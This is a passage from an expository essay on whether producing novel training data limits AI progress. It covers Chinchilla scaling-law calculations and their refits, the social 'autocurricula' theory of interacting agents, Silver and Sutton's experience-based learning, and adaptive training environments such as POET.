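# Whether generating new training data, rather than absorbing it, limits AI progress

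## Absorbing data, generating data, and what it means for one to be the limit

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs acquire abilities from examples or experience, without a programmer writing out the rules. A chatbot such as ChatGPT learns language mostly from trillions of words of text, and a Go program gets its strength mostly from millions of games. Both need data and a procedure that turns the data into ability. The procedures have improved a great deal, and some researchers now think that data has become the scarcer of the two and that AI systems will have to generate much of it themselves. Others disagree. Judging between these views requires knowing how learning programs get their data, when data counts as new, and how to tell which input is limiting a system.

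### Where a learner's data come from

Language models start by training on a fixed dataset, which developers collect beforehand and the model cannot change. Developers gather web pages, books and computer code, split them into tokens (units of text about three quarters of an English word long) and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. A model trained only on text from before 2020 cannot learn who won an election in 2024, however long it trains.

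In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives rewards and repeats the actions that brought them. A program learning a maze tries turns at random, scores a point at the exit, and from then on favours the turns that led there. It generates its own data, since what it sees next depends on what it does now. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, point out that such a program can produce data in a simulator indefinitely, yet the results are usually not dramatic, as they should be if ability simply grew with the amount of data. In a small, unchanging world, the program ends up performing the same actions in the same situations and stops learning.

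*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a solitaire version of Go. A lone player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best plan is to line the edge of the board, and once a learner has found that plan, it would learn nothing more from another million games.

That learner has at least reached the best solution. Many others stall at a local optimum, a behaviour that no small change improves although a very different one would be better. For example, a simulated robot that crawls quickly may never walk, because its first attempts to stand up slow it down. The usual remedy is exploration, which means trying actions that do not currently look best in order to find better ones, as a commuter does by occasionally taking an unfamiliar road. Exploration takes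 time away from improving what already works. It can also fail to find complicated skills. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the program already shows occasionally, and, as Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note, chance may take so long to produce a complicated skill that the program never receives a reward to learn from. Even a designer who strikes the right balance between exploring and improving still has to choose a direction in which to explore.

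Self-play avoids part of this problem in games. A program trains against current or past copies of itself, as TD-Gammon did in the 1990s to become competitive with human experts at backgammon. A beginner that trained against a grandmaster would lose every game and never receive a reward. Against a copy of itself, it wins about half the time, and its opponent improves along with it.

### Producing data and learning from them

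AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, generates and absorbs data in separate steps. It generates data by playing games, searching through possible continuations to find better moves than its neural network would pick unaided. It absorbs the data, in the sense of extracting ability from it, by training the network on those games. The improved network then guides the next round of search. Either step can fail while the other works. The solitaire player, for example, still absorbs its games well, but they no longer contain anything useful.

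Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, make a slightly different distinction, between "learning from data" and "learning what data to learn from". They treat acquiring data as exploration for every kind of learner, so choosing documents for a fixed dataset is part of the same problem as choosing moves in a game. Their wider notion is a useful reminder that data can be new to a learner without being newly produced. For example, a newly scanned archive of old letters is new to a model that wasn't trained on it.

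Novel data are data that a given learner could not already predict and that improve it once it has learned them. Random digits don't qualify because, although the learner cannot predict them, studying them makes it no better at anything. A text it knows by heart doesn't qualify either, because the learner can already predict it.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical version of the idea. In this version, an observer watches a system produce a series of artifacts, such as designs, articles or game strategies, and uses all the artifacts up to time t to predict the one at a later time T. The expected error of that prediction is ℓ(t, T).

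- The series is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a T′ beyond T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). Something harder to foresee is always still to come.
- The series is learnable if ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T. Having seen more of the series makes any given later artifact easier to predict.

They call a system open-ended for an observer if its output is both novel and learnable to that observer. A television showing static is not open-ended, because the observer soon learns that the picture is uniformly random, and from then on the expected error stops changing, so the static is no longer novel. If somebody keeps switching to arbitrary new channels, the output stays novel, but it isn't learnable because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

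Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. In another example, a system designs aircraft. A mouse can neither predict the designs nor learn from them, a student of aerospace engineering can learn from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of the subject understands them but finds nothing new. The observer's memory also matters. A person reading Wikipedia in a sensible order would find it open-ended only until they began to forget the earlier articles. At that point, Wikipedia would still contain good material, but the reader would have run out of capacity to absorb it.

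Their definition is stricter than a definition of "novel data" needs to be, because it requires an endless series, whereas a single batch of data can help one learner once. It also lets the observer choose which error to measure. A model that memorises football scores lowers its error on football scores, but whether this is an improvement depends on what one wanted from the model.

### A test for the binding constraint

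To claim that data limits progress is to compare data with other inputs. An input is the limit if spending a given amount on more of it would now raise performance more than spending the same amount on any other input. Identifying the limit requires choosing a measure of performance, a way to price the inputs, and a starting point, and the answer can change with any of these choices.

The best-studied case is the training of language models on fixed datasets. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters in size, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the results:

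L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of training tokens. L is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because even an ideal predictor can't foresee text perfectly. A/N^α is what the model's finite size adds to the loss, and B/D^β is what training on a finite number of tokens adds. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

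Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. For each token, every parameter requires about two operations when the model makes its prediction and four more when the training procedure works backwards to correct the model. Doubling N therefore increases computation by the same amount as doubling D.

For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the size penalty is 406.4/(10^12)^0.34, or 0.034, and the data penalty is 410.7/(1.5 × 10^13)^0.28, or 0.084. The loss comes to 1.808. Doubling the data multiplies the data penalty by 2^−0.28, about 0.82, and lowers the loss by 0.0148. Doubling the model multiplies the size penalty by 2^−0.34, about 0.79, and lowers the loss by 0.0071. Either step raises training compute from 9 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26 operations. On these coefficients, data are the binding constraint, because doubling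 them lowers the loss about twice as much as doubling the model.

The formula also implies a minimum loss for a fixed amount of data. If D stays at 15 trillion while N grows without limit, the size penalty vanishes and the loss approaches 1.69 + 0.084 = 1.774. An infinitely large model would therefore remove less than a third of the gap between 1.808 and the ideal 1.69. Reducing the rest would require more data or a training method that learns more from each token, which in the formula means a smaller B or a larger β. At this scale, a small improvement in absorption can substitute for a large increase in data. With B unchanged, raising β from 0.28 to about 0.286 would lower the loss as much as doubling the data.

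The same sensitivity makes the worked example fragile. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and refitted the formula. It found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had added further bias. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives a separate fit to C4, a large collection of web text. The table applies each set of coefficients to the same model, which has 1 trillion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens.

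| Coefficients | Size penalty | Data penalty | Gain from doubling the model | Gain from doubling the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.034 | 0.084 | 0.0071 | 0.0148 |
| The same, unrounded | 0.035 | 0.072 | 0.0072 | 0.0130 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.0069 | 0.0071 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.0066 | 0.0073 |

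Either refit nearly eliminates the advantage of data. The refits deserve more trust, at least on this point. The original coefficients imply that a model should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas those of Besiroglu and colleagues imply about 20, and only the lower figure agrees with the two other methods in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the figure of about 20 holds even when one recounts the original models' parameters in ways that differ by up to 15 per cent. By then the original coefficients had already shaped the debate. A popular blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist used them to illustrate the idea that developers might be running out of data, according to *Chinchilla Scaling*, a web page on the refit by the research institute Epoch AI.

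The choice of coefficients hardly matters for the models of 2022. Gopher, a DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, about one token per parameter. Doubling its data would have lowered the loss by 0.044 on the published coefficients and by 0.030 on those of Besiroglu and colleagues, while doubling the model's size would have lowered it by 0.011 on either set. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction by using as much computing as Gopher had used to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times the data. Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, compared with Gopher's 60.0 per cent. Smaller changes to the training method may have contributed, but data were plainly the binding constraint on Gopher.

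A developer who can get unlimited tokens will keep shifting money to whichever input gives the larger return, until additional spending on either gives the same return. The ratio of 20 to 1 describes that balance. Data can remain the binding constraint for long only if something stops the developer from getting more at the same price. The formula leaves out that price, since it includes the cost of the computation used to train on a token but treats the token itself as free.

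Two recent papers suggest caution about its exact numbers. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) shows that model size and data interact: increasing both lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. A formula that adds separate terms for model size and data cannot express this, and on the largest runs in the paper's two test sets it missed the true loss by an average of 2.5 and 5.2 per cent. Even a 1 per cent error on a loss of 1.8 is 0.018, more than any gain in the table, although such errors partly cancel when comparing two neighbouring predictions. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) looked for alternative coefficients that matched four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard fit. At 300 times the largest training budget in each set, these fits' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors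 of 14 to 146. The trillion-parameter example also extrapolates far, to a model some 60 times larger than any in the original experiments.

The existence of a loss floor is better established than its value. A floor also appears in the formula that Videau and colleagues propose, and in another from *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which treats model size and data as a smooth bottleneck. In both formulas, if the amount of data is fixed, the loss approaches a limit that depends only on the data as the model grows.

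### What the loss law leaves out

D measures the number of tokens but not their quality. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) adds a quality term to the formula because a billion clean tokens may be worth far more than a billion noisy or redundant ones. Hoffmann and colleagues themselves suspected that larger datasets would help only if the quality was high. A developer can therefore get a better model by filtering a dataset, even though filtering only lowers D in the original formula.

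*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for reaching the lowest training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use deliberately train small models on far more data than that, because small models are cheaper to run. If only training costs count, model size is then the main limit, but developers accept it to save money later.

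The formula fits self-generated data poorly because it assumes that the tokens come from one unchanging source, whereas a learner that produces its own data changes the source as it improves. Generating data also takes computation. By the same accounting as before, a model needs about two operations per parameter to write a token, so generating a dataset with a model of equal size adds about a third to the computation needed to train on it, and more if most attempts fail and are discarded. A fair test of whether generated data are worth having must include this extra computation.

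Finally, loss measures how well a model predicts text, and prediction and ability don't always improve together. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every category of a large test collection, yet it scored lower on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics (32 against 37 per cent) and formal logic (33 against 36). This is weak evidence, because the differences are small and guessing alone would score 25 per cent. In a clearer case, Hughes and colleagues observe that AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, came to play moves that human professionals would seldom choose but that beat the best of them. A test of how well the program predicted human games would have counted those moves as errors.

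## The argument that new data must come from interacting agents

AlphaGo found its unfamiliar moves by playing against versions of itself. Two papers build a general theory on cases like this. Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind published the first in 2019 and called it a manifesto. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, including Leibo, developed the theory in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. Both groups object to treating intelligence as something an agent has by itself, which they call solipsistic. They propose that intelligent systems could keep improving by generating new data for one another as they compete and cooperate. Their agents include animals as well as computer programs, and in the 2019 paper also species, companies and whole societies, since all of these adapt to what others do.

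### Why other sources of data might run out

A learner with a fixed dataset can learn only the relationships in that dataset. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues illustrate this with the double-slit experiment, which Thomas Young described in the early 1800s. When light passes through two narrow slits onto a screen, it forms a row of bright and dark bands, as overlapping waves would, rather than the two bright strips expected from a stream of particles. They write that a program that had learned all human knowledge from before the experiment would have had no way of predicting the bands.

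Christiaan Huygens published a wave theory of light in 1690, so a program with access to the libraries of 1800 could have worked out that light would form bright and dark bands if it were a wave. But the same libraries contained Isaac Newton's theory that light consists of particles, and the program could not have learned which theory was right without someone doing an experiment.

The authors think the limit matters now because learning algorithms have become good enough at absorbing data to use up what people produce. Large models already match people on many language tasks, and as they outpace human writers, "the collective output of human culture may become the bottleneck". But the success of learning algorithms doesn't show that human output is now the limit, because a model can do well on many tasks and still have learned only part of what its training text could teach it. Under the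 loss formula, a slightly better training method can be worth as much as doubling the data. Whether human output is the limit therefore depends on how much text remains and how much more a model could learn from it.

A program that gathers its own data by acting can still run out of things to learn if it is alone in a small, unchanging world, like the solitaire Go player. Leibo and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to adapt to a diverse set of complex environments, so a lone learner can become more intelligent only if somebody keeps supplying it with more varied and more complex ones. Researchers had been building these by hand, creating three-dimensional worlds in which agents found their way through mazes, foraged over rough ground, and took tests of visual search and memory borrowed from psychology. Building such worlds is slow, much like designing video games, and the difficulty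 of producing enough of them is called "the problem problem".

AI may now be able to do part of this work. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report co-written by Leibo and Graepel, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI coding assistants could help produce simulators where good ones are lacking. That would ease the problem problem without adding a second agent to any of the worlds, although someone would still have to judge which worlds were worth learning in.

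Another remedy is to make the program curious, by rewarding it for reaching situations it hasn't met before or by letting it set its own goals. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think this helps only partly, because curiosity has the usual drawbacks of exploration, including the need for a designer to choose its direction. A curious robot in a kitchen could study the drips from the tap, the scratches on the floor or the effect of heat on eggs. All three are new to it, but only studying the eggs would help it learn to cook. Some designers reward a program for pursuing the goals on which it is making the most progress, but this might still lead the robot to study the drips, because it could make excellent progress at predicting them.

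Recent language-model agents show a similar gap between novelty and usefulness. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), agents working on machine-learning competitions found novel approaches but could not turn them into better results. The agents went on to refine the new approach in 87 per cent of episodes, so they weren't simply giving up too early.

### How other agents keep learning going

Solitaire Go becomes a very different game when a second player places a white stone after each black one. The white stones and the territory they enclose stop black from expanding, so lining the edge no longer works against a competent opponent. The resulting game has occupied millions of people for thousands of years. The board hasn't changed, and no engineer has to keep making the task harder, because each player's improvement gives the other a new problem to solve. Leibo and colleagues call such a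 self-generated series of challenges an autocurriculum.

By a challenge they mean a change in how well one way of behaving pays compared with others. In their simplest illustration, two players each choose between strategies A and B. While the other player chooses A, the learner gets the same payoff, a, whatever it does, so its choice makes no difference. If the other player switches to B, the learner gets c from choosing A and d from choosing B. Now suppose that the other player chooses B with probability p. The learner's average payoffs are:

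- from A: (1 − p)a + pc
- from B: (1 − p)a + pd

The difference between them is p(d − c), which is zero until the other player begins to change.

This can lead a learner to something new without any deliberate exploration. Let a = 1, c = 0 and d = 3, and suppose that the learner has tried both strategies, found that each yields 1, and settled on A. When the other player starts choosing B a fifth of the time, the learner's average from A falls to 0.8. Its estimate for B is still 1, so if it always chooses what looks best, it will switch to B, which now yields 1.4 on average. Leibo and colleagues call this exploration by exploitation. The learner always follows the best behaviour it knows, but reaches new situations because others change which behaviour is best, so it doesn't have to set aside time for moves that look inferior.

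This mechanism fails in the same example if c is 1. The reward from A then stays the same, and the learner never finds out that B has improved, however large d becomes. Other agents get this kind of learner to try something new by making its habitual choice less rewarding. If they only create an opportunity elsewhere, the learner needs some other reason to look for it. Leibo and colleagues do count opportunities as challenges. Their example is an animal carried by chance to an uninhabited island, where it can forage in ways that competition ruled out on the mainland. But that animal reaches the opportunity by accident rather than by exploring.

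A learner must also be able to carry out the strategy it switches to. Deciding to surround an opponent's stones is easier than finding the moves that do it, and the manifesto treats these as separate things to learn. If the new strategy required a skill far beyond the learner, it would again have to wait for chance to produce a complicated behaviour. The manifesto argues that agents who adapt to each other tend to have similar abilities, so each challenge is only a little harder than the last. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues compare this to cheetahs and gazelles. Slightly faster cheetahs lead to slightly faster gazelles, which favour still faster cheetahs, so early gazelles never had to escape cheetahs as fast as modern ones.

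If each new behaviour creates the conditions for the next and the process doesn't settle down, they call the result compounding innovation. Because each innovation builds on earlier ones, exploration and improvement no longer compete for the learner's time, and the designer doesn't have to choose a direction.

Their evidence that this can happen comes from nature and history. Early photosynthesising organisms produced most of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and many later organisms evolved to depend on it. Human societies keep changing the rules their members live by, so people must adapt just to keep up. This cultural process also produced the text that language models train on.

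### Three kinds of social structure

Not every group of agents keeps innovating. Two players of rock-paper-scissors can adapt to each other forever, cycling from rock to paper to scissors and back, without learning anything new. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues therefore look for kinds of interaction that could sustain innovation, and they find three in biology.

In collective living, agents affect one another because they are close together, regardless of which individuals they are. Bacteria respond to signals from their neighbours, plants and animals raise alarms, and groups of rats learn mazes together. Competition in such groups can drive new behaviour. When a growing population runs short of resources, individuals who find neglected ones do better, an idea that Leibo and others turned into an algorithm called Malthusian reinforcement learning. Arms races like that of the cheetah and the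 gazelle can build up skills step by step. But competition often prevents a group from cooperating even when everyone would gain from it. Arms races can also stop producing new skills. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the range of strategies worth playing shrinks as the players improve, and they learn less and less from each other.

An animal that remembers who helped it can return favours. Once animals exchange favours, some can gain by accepting help without returning it. Others then benefit from detecting these cheats, and the cheats benefit from hiding their behaviour better. This is an example of Machiavellian selection, an evolutionary pressure in which individuals gain by predicting and manipulating others while remaining hard to predict themselves. One theory of human evolution holds that this pressure increased intelligence until anatomy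 prevented brains from growing any larger.

Relationships also allow social learning, which means acquiring behaviour by observing, copying or being taught by others. Social learning spreads innovations through a group but doesn't create them on its own. It can even suppress them. If innovating is hard or risky, copying may be so much more beneficial that few individuals innovate, which leaves less worth copying.

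A major evolutionary transition occurs when cooperating units form a larger unit that natural selection can act on. Single cells formed multicellular bodies this way, and insects formed colonies with specialised workers. The larger unit then shapes what its members experience. During mammalian development, for example, the body produces more cells than it needs, and competition removes those that haven't formed the right connections.

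Such a larger unit is useful to a learning system because it can break deadlocks. Suppose all members of a group would be better off if everyone changed their behaviour, but anyone who changed alone would lose. No member that follows its own rewards will change first. A group that competes with other groups, however, benefits from changing what its members experience, so that each faces a simple choice in which cooperating earns more reward, and they all switch together.

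Leibo and colleagues describe how human institutions also create new problems as they solve old ones. Farmers who share a pasture each gain by grazing more animals, until the grass is gone. They can agree to punish anyone who overgrazes, but punishing people takes effort, and everyone would rather leave it to someone else. If they hire watchmen, someone has to make sure the watchmen do their job. In this account, a group's internal conflicts can generate an autocurriculum without an outside rival.

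### What the authors concede

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues say that existing multi-agent algorithms fail at compounding innovation. Such systems usually converge on fixed or repeating behaviour. Game-playing programs have exploited arms races, and other programs have learned to follow a more knowledgeable agent through a maze, but each mechanism has had only partial success by itself. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues "posit" that a system combining all of them is more likely to succeed, but they don't describe one in detail. They suggest letting some parts emerge, such as the way a group aligns its members' incentives, and engineering others, such as a module for curiosity or for social learning.

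The combination makes some sense, since relationships can allow forms of cooperation that competition alone often cannot produce. But the mechanisms could interfere with one another. Copying can suppress innovation, as the paper notes, and a group that controls its members' experience may leave them little room to try anything new. Only building such systems can show which effect is stronger.

Leibo and colleagues were no more certain in 2019. They asked whether autocurricula would generate enough variety to solve the "problem problem", and answered "Perhaps not." They also left open how to establish in a computer the feedback loops they credit with human progress. They concluded only that a research programme limited to replicating individual abilities, such as memory and planning, is "likely incomplete".

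The Point's *A social network for AI!* (2023), apparently a repost of the editorial that accompanied the later paper, welcomes the vision but describes efforts to turn it into practical tools as being at an early stage. It compares the proposal with autotelic agents, which set their own goals, and mentions a plan to place such agents in a social setting where they could learn language and culture.

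Large groups of AI agents now exist, but size alone hasn't made them inventive. *Superminds Test* (2026) studied MoltBook, a site where AI agents post and reply to each other. As a group, the agents did no better than individual frontier models on complex reasoning, rarely combined scattered information, and often failed at trivial coordination. This is only an indirect test of the theory, because solving set problems together is different from innovating over time. Most posts also received no reply, so the agents had little chance to influence one another, which is the theory's first requirement.

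### Whether the data have to come from other agents

The double-slit experiment is a poor argument for having more agents. A single robot with a lamp, a screen and a card with two slits could have seen the interference bands. If a simulator's designers had believed that light consists of particles, it would have shown two strips instead, even to a million programs interacting inside it. A program that knows only what people knew before the experiment needs to observe nature, and other agents are neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

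The best reply is that a lone robot would have had no reason to run Young's two-slit experiment. There are endless possible experiments, and this one matters mainly to someone who knows that two theories of light disagree. Young's society had produced both theories and honoured people who settled such disputes. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that institutions use reputation, punishment and economic incentives to direct individuals towards what a society needs. On this view, competition and institutions decide which experiments get done, even though the results come from nature.

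This is a good reply, but it changes the claim. The data now come from nature, and the agents choose which data to collect. A single program could also do this by taking both theories from its training text, calculating where their predictions differ most, and running that experiment first. Rival scientists might choose better, for instance because each has a motive to find the flaw in the other's theory, or worse, if they all chase the same fashionable result. Finding out would require giving a single planner and a competing group the same budget and comparing what they discover.

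The Go example has a similar gap. A second player makes the game practically inexhaustible, but the players still learn only about Go, and someone chose that direction by choosing the game. The lone player ran out of things to learn because solitaire Go is shallow. One can also do mathematics alone under fixed rules, and never run out of theorems. The premise about solitary learners concerns small, unchanging worlds, so it supports enlarging the learner's world as much as it supports adding other agents.

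A larger world may not be enough, because a learner that always follows the best behaviour it knows can settle in the first part that suits it and leave the rest unexplored. A rival can give it a reason to leave, but so can a drought, or a program that redesigns the environment whenever the learner settles. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues include such adaptive environments among their examples of autocurricula. The program is a possible counterexample to the claim that new data require interacting agents, unless it counts as an agent itself, in which case the claim is close to true by definition.

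It is also unclear how separate the agents need to be. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that intelligence is inherently social, and cites findings that advanced models simulate interactions among several agents internally and reason more accurately as a result. This supports the view that an exchange between different perspectives is useful, but it also means that one model may be able to produce some of that exchange by itself. A population of separate learners would have to offer something more, such as experience that a single model doesn't have.

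Later work by the same researchers fits the weaker claim that other agents are one promising source of new data. Genewein and colleagues cite both papers when they discuss a possible data shortage, but they also list search, simulation and interaction with users as ways around it. They think a shortage may slow progress without fundamentally blocking it.

### Whether human origins show what machines need

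The 2023 paper's main evidence that compounding innovation is possible at all comes from evolution and human culture. DeepMind's page for the paper, which gives it the alternative title *No agent is an island*, draws a strong conclusion from this evidence. According to the abstract there, the findings "suggest constraints on the space of workable algorithms" for anyone who wants to reverse-engineer intelligence. This follows only if social interaction caused human intelligence and machines have no other good route to it.

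The cause is hard to establish from a single case. Many animals live in groups, compete and deceive one another, and Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that nothing about their proposed mechanisms suggests a weaker effect in other species. They think humans differ in having an exceptionally long cultural memory, which keeps societies from repeating the same cycles. They propose two feedback loops. One is cumulative culture, in which people pass on knowledge and improve it. The other is self-domestication, in which people in small societies jointly punished violent individuals, sometimes by killing them, and humans became more tolerant over many generations. Tolerance may have allowed better communication and eventually language, which made it easier to agree on whom to punish.

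These are plausible hypotheses with rivals. For the theory that social rivalry made humans intelligent, the manifesto cites an article by Robin Dunbar and Susanne Shultz with the title *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*

Some of the biology suggests the opposite. The members of tightly integrated groups tend to become simpler. Specialised castes of social insects have smaller brains, and in social mammals, brain size declines as group members become more closely related and divide up their work. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues explain that clever members can threaten a group's control over them, and conclude that a major transition may eventually limit its own production of new data. They treat human culture as an exception, because people move between overlapping groups and keep their general abilities while specialising. An AI system modelled on an ant colony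 might therefore run smoothly but discover very little.

Even if social life did make humans intelligent, evolution had limits that AI developers don't share. It couldn't plan ahead, restart a lineage from a saved copy, or give a newborn everything its species had learned. Language models start with much of what human culture has written down. Genewein and colleagues also note that AI systems have fast and detailed access to their own code, so redesign could do more for them than genetic change has done for humans since our species appeared.

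Petter Holme (2026), in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, doubts that human society is a good model for AI agents. He was responding to Evans and colleagues, but his objection also applies here. Groups produce collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence, and he takes the diminishing returns in academic science as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't really scale. Past progress shows that intelligence outweighed stupidity for a long time, but he suggests that the two may now balance, in which case AI agents that imitate human society would get stuck where it does. He recommends finding out whether this is true before building on the analogy.

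## Other accounts of what limits progress

Someone who doubts that AI agents should imitate human society can still agree that AI systems need new data. Other researchers doubt that data is the main limit and point instead to the way machines learn, the supply of computing power, or the difficulty of judging what AI systems produce. These views are hard to tell apart while every input is scarce, so it helps to ask what would happen under each one if novel data became free and plentiful.

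### One agent in a rich world

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, agree with the social theorists that human data is running out. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning. They argue that imitating people can reproduce human abilities but probably can't exceed them in many important subjects. Developers have already used most of the text that could improve a strong model, or soon will. A fixed procedure for generating more text would help only briefly, because an improving model would soon learn all it could from it. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from the results of their own actions.

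Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for proving theorems. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated 100 million more by working with a formal proving system, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Humans wrote only about one in a thousand of the proofs, and a proof checker provided the feedback instead of an opponent.

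Few tasks have a proof checker, but Silver and Sutton think the world supplies plenty of other feedback. Developers often train models on the verdicts of human raters, who judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. An agent that depends on those verdicts can't discover a strategy that the raters underrate. If an agent invents a cake recipe, an expert can guess from the recipe whether the cake will be good, or someone can bake the cake and taste it. Silver and Sutton call the taster's report a grounded reward, because it measures the result of following the recipe. Exam results could serve as grounded rewards for a language tutor, and tensile strength could for an agent that designs materials. Silver and Sutton also want agents to keep learning for months or years, so that a health assistant could find out whether last spring's advice improved its user's sleep.

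Silver and Sutton support this with an argument much like the one about the double slit. An agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical event as the work of spirits, and people moved beyond such beliefs by running experiments. Silver and Sutton conclude that agents need contact with the world, but they do not conclude that agents need each other.

Other learners still play a part in Silver and Sutton's account. They count people as part of an agent's environment, and note that a dog learns entirely from experience even though some of that experience involves humans. Many of the past successes they list, including backgammon, Go and chess, came from self-play. AlphaProof is better evidence that an agent can learn without other learners.

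Both men have since started companies to pursue the idea. Huang and Lin of Sequoia, a venture-capital firm that backs Silver's company, describe it in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as building a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, without any initial training on human data. Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* introduces Oak Lab, which Sutton founded with a former student, and reports that both founders consider synthetic data "a big mistake". Silver's plan goes further than the 2025 paper, whose main example began with human proofs. A system that became generally capable without first training on human data would be strong evidence for his approach.

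If Silver and Sutton are right, abundant new data would let AI systems surpass human ability wherever they could observe the results of their actions, and a single agent would benefit as much as a group of agents.

However, an agent that learns from its own experience can trap itself. Jiang and colleagues imagine a shopping assistant that finds good deals on Amazon. It visits Amazon more often, gets better at using the site, earns more reward there, and eventually stops looking anywhere else, even if other shops are cheaper. In symbols, the assistant is stuck at settings θ* when

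θ* = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ*)}[L(Z, θ)]

D(θ*) is the data that an assistant with settings θ* collects, and L(Z, θ) is the error that settings θ would make on Z, a piece of that data. The equation holds when θ* gives the lowest average error on D(θ*). Retraining on that data then changes nothing, although different data might lead to better settings. The assistant can already explore the whole web, but it lacks something to steer it towards experience it can learn from.

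### Worlds that adapt to the learner

One solution is to have a second program redesign the learner's world. Suppose that a teacher program builds mazes for a student program. If the teacher earned points whenever the student failed, it would build mazes with no exit. Researchers can instead reward the teacher with the student's regret, which is the best possible score in a maze minus the student's score:

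- In a maze with no exit, the best possible score is 0 and the student gets 0, so the regret is 0.
- In an easy maze, the best possible score is 1 and the student gets 1, so the regret is again 0.
- In a maze with a confusing detour, the best possible score is 0.9 and the student gets 0.3, so the regret is 0.6.

The teacher therefore builds the maze with the detour. Once the student has mastered it, the student's regret on that maze falls to zero, and the teacher has to find another one. If the two reach a point where neither can gain by changing its strategy, the student has made its worst possible regret as small as it can.

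Nobody knows the best possible score in a new maze, so regret has to be estimated. PAIRED, an early method, trains a second student and uses the difference between the two students' scores, which means it again depends on other learners. Regret is also an imperfect guide to what is worth learning. Jiang and colleagues add that the student must be able to improve efficiently, and that the lessons of different worlds mustn't conflict. A student would learn little about doors if red ones led to the exit in half the mazes and to a pit in the others.

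Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley built POET, an influential early system of this kind, in 2019. It trained simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses. POET repeatedly altered the courses by adding gaps, stumps and rough ground, and kept the new versions that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also tried walkers from one course on the others. In one case, a walker on flat ground had settled into moving without fully standing up. POET moved a copy of it to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up to get over them. POET then moved the copy back to flat ground, where it went on to walk better than the original. The researchers also trained new walkers from scratch on some of POET's hardest courses, and those walkers failed.

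In POET, changing the landscape was enough to get a robot out of the local optimum of crawling and never walking. The walkers didn't compete with each other, so POET shows that a learner doesn't need a rival to get unstuck, although it did copy successful walkers from course to course, which resembles social learning. But POET could vary only a few features of the ground, so the walkers could learn only to cross obstacles.

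DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023) used a far larger range of tasks. According to Genewein and colleagues, a program generated a very large set of them with simple rules, and an automatic procedure selected which simulated experience to train on. They describe the tasks as multi-agent and say the complexity came from the agents' increasingly complex behaviour. The Adaptive Agent is therefore good evidence that generated worlds can provide useful training data, but not that a single learner can improve without other agents.

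To avoid running out of things to vary, Jiang and colleagues propose searching through computer programs, each of which defines an entire environment. The search would look for an environment m with a high value of

C(m, π) + α_D Σ_i Δ_D(m, m_i) − Σ_k α_k Δ_G(m, m_k)

C(m, π) is how much an agent that now behaves according to π could learn in m. The next term rewards distance from the environments m_i that the search has already found, so that it doesn't keep producing near-copies. The last term penalises distance from examples m_k of tasks that people care about. Without it, the search would mostly produce broken or pointless programs. If the examples were recipes, a kitchen robot would get more credit for studying eggs than for studying drips from a tap. The α's are weights.

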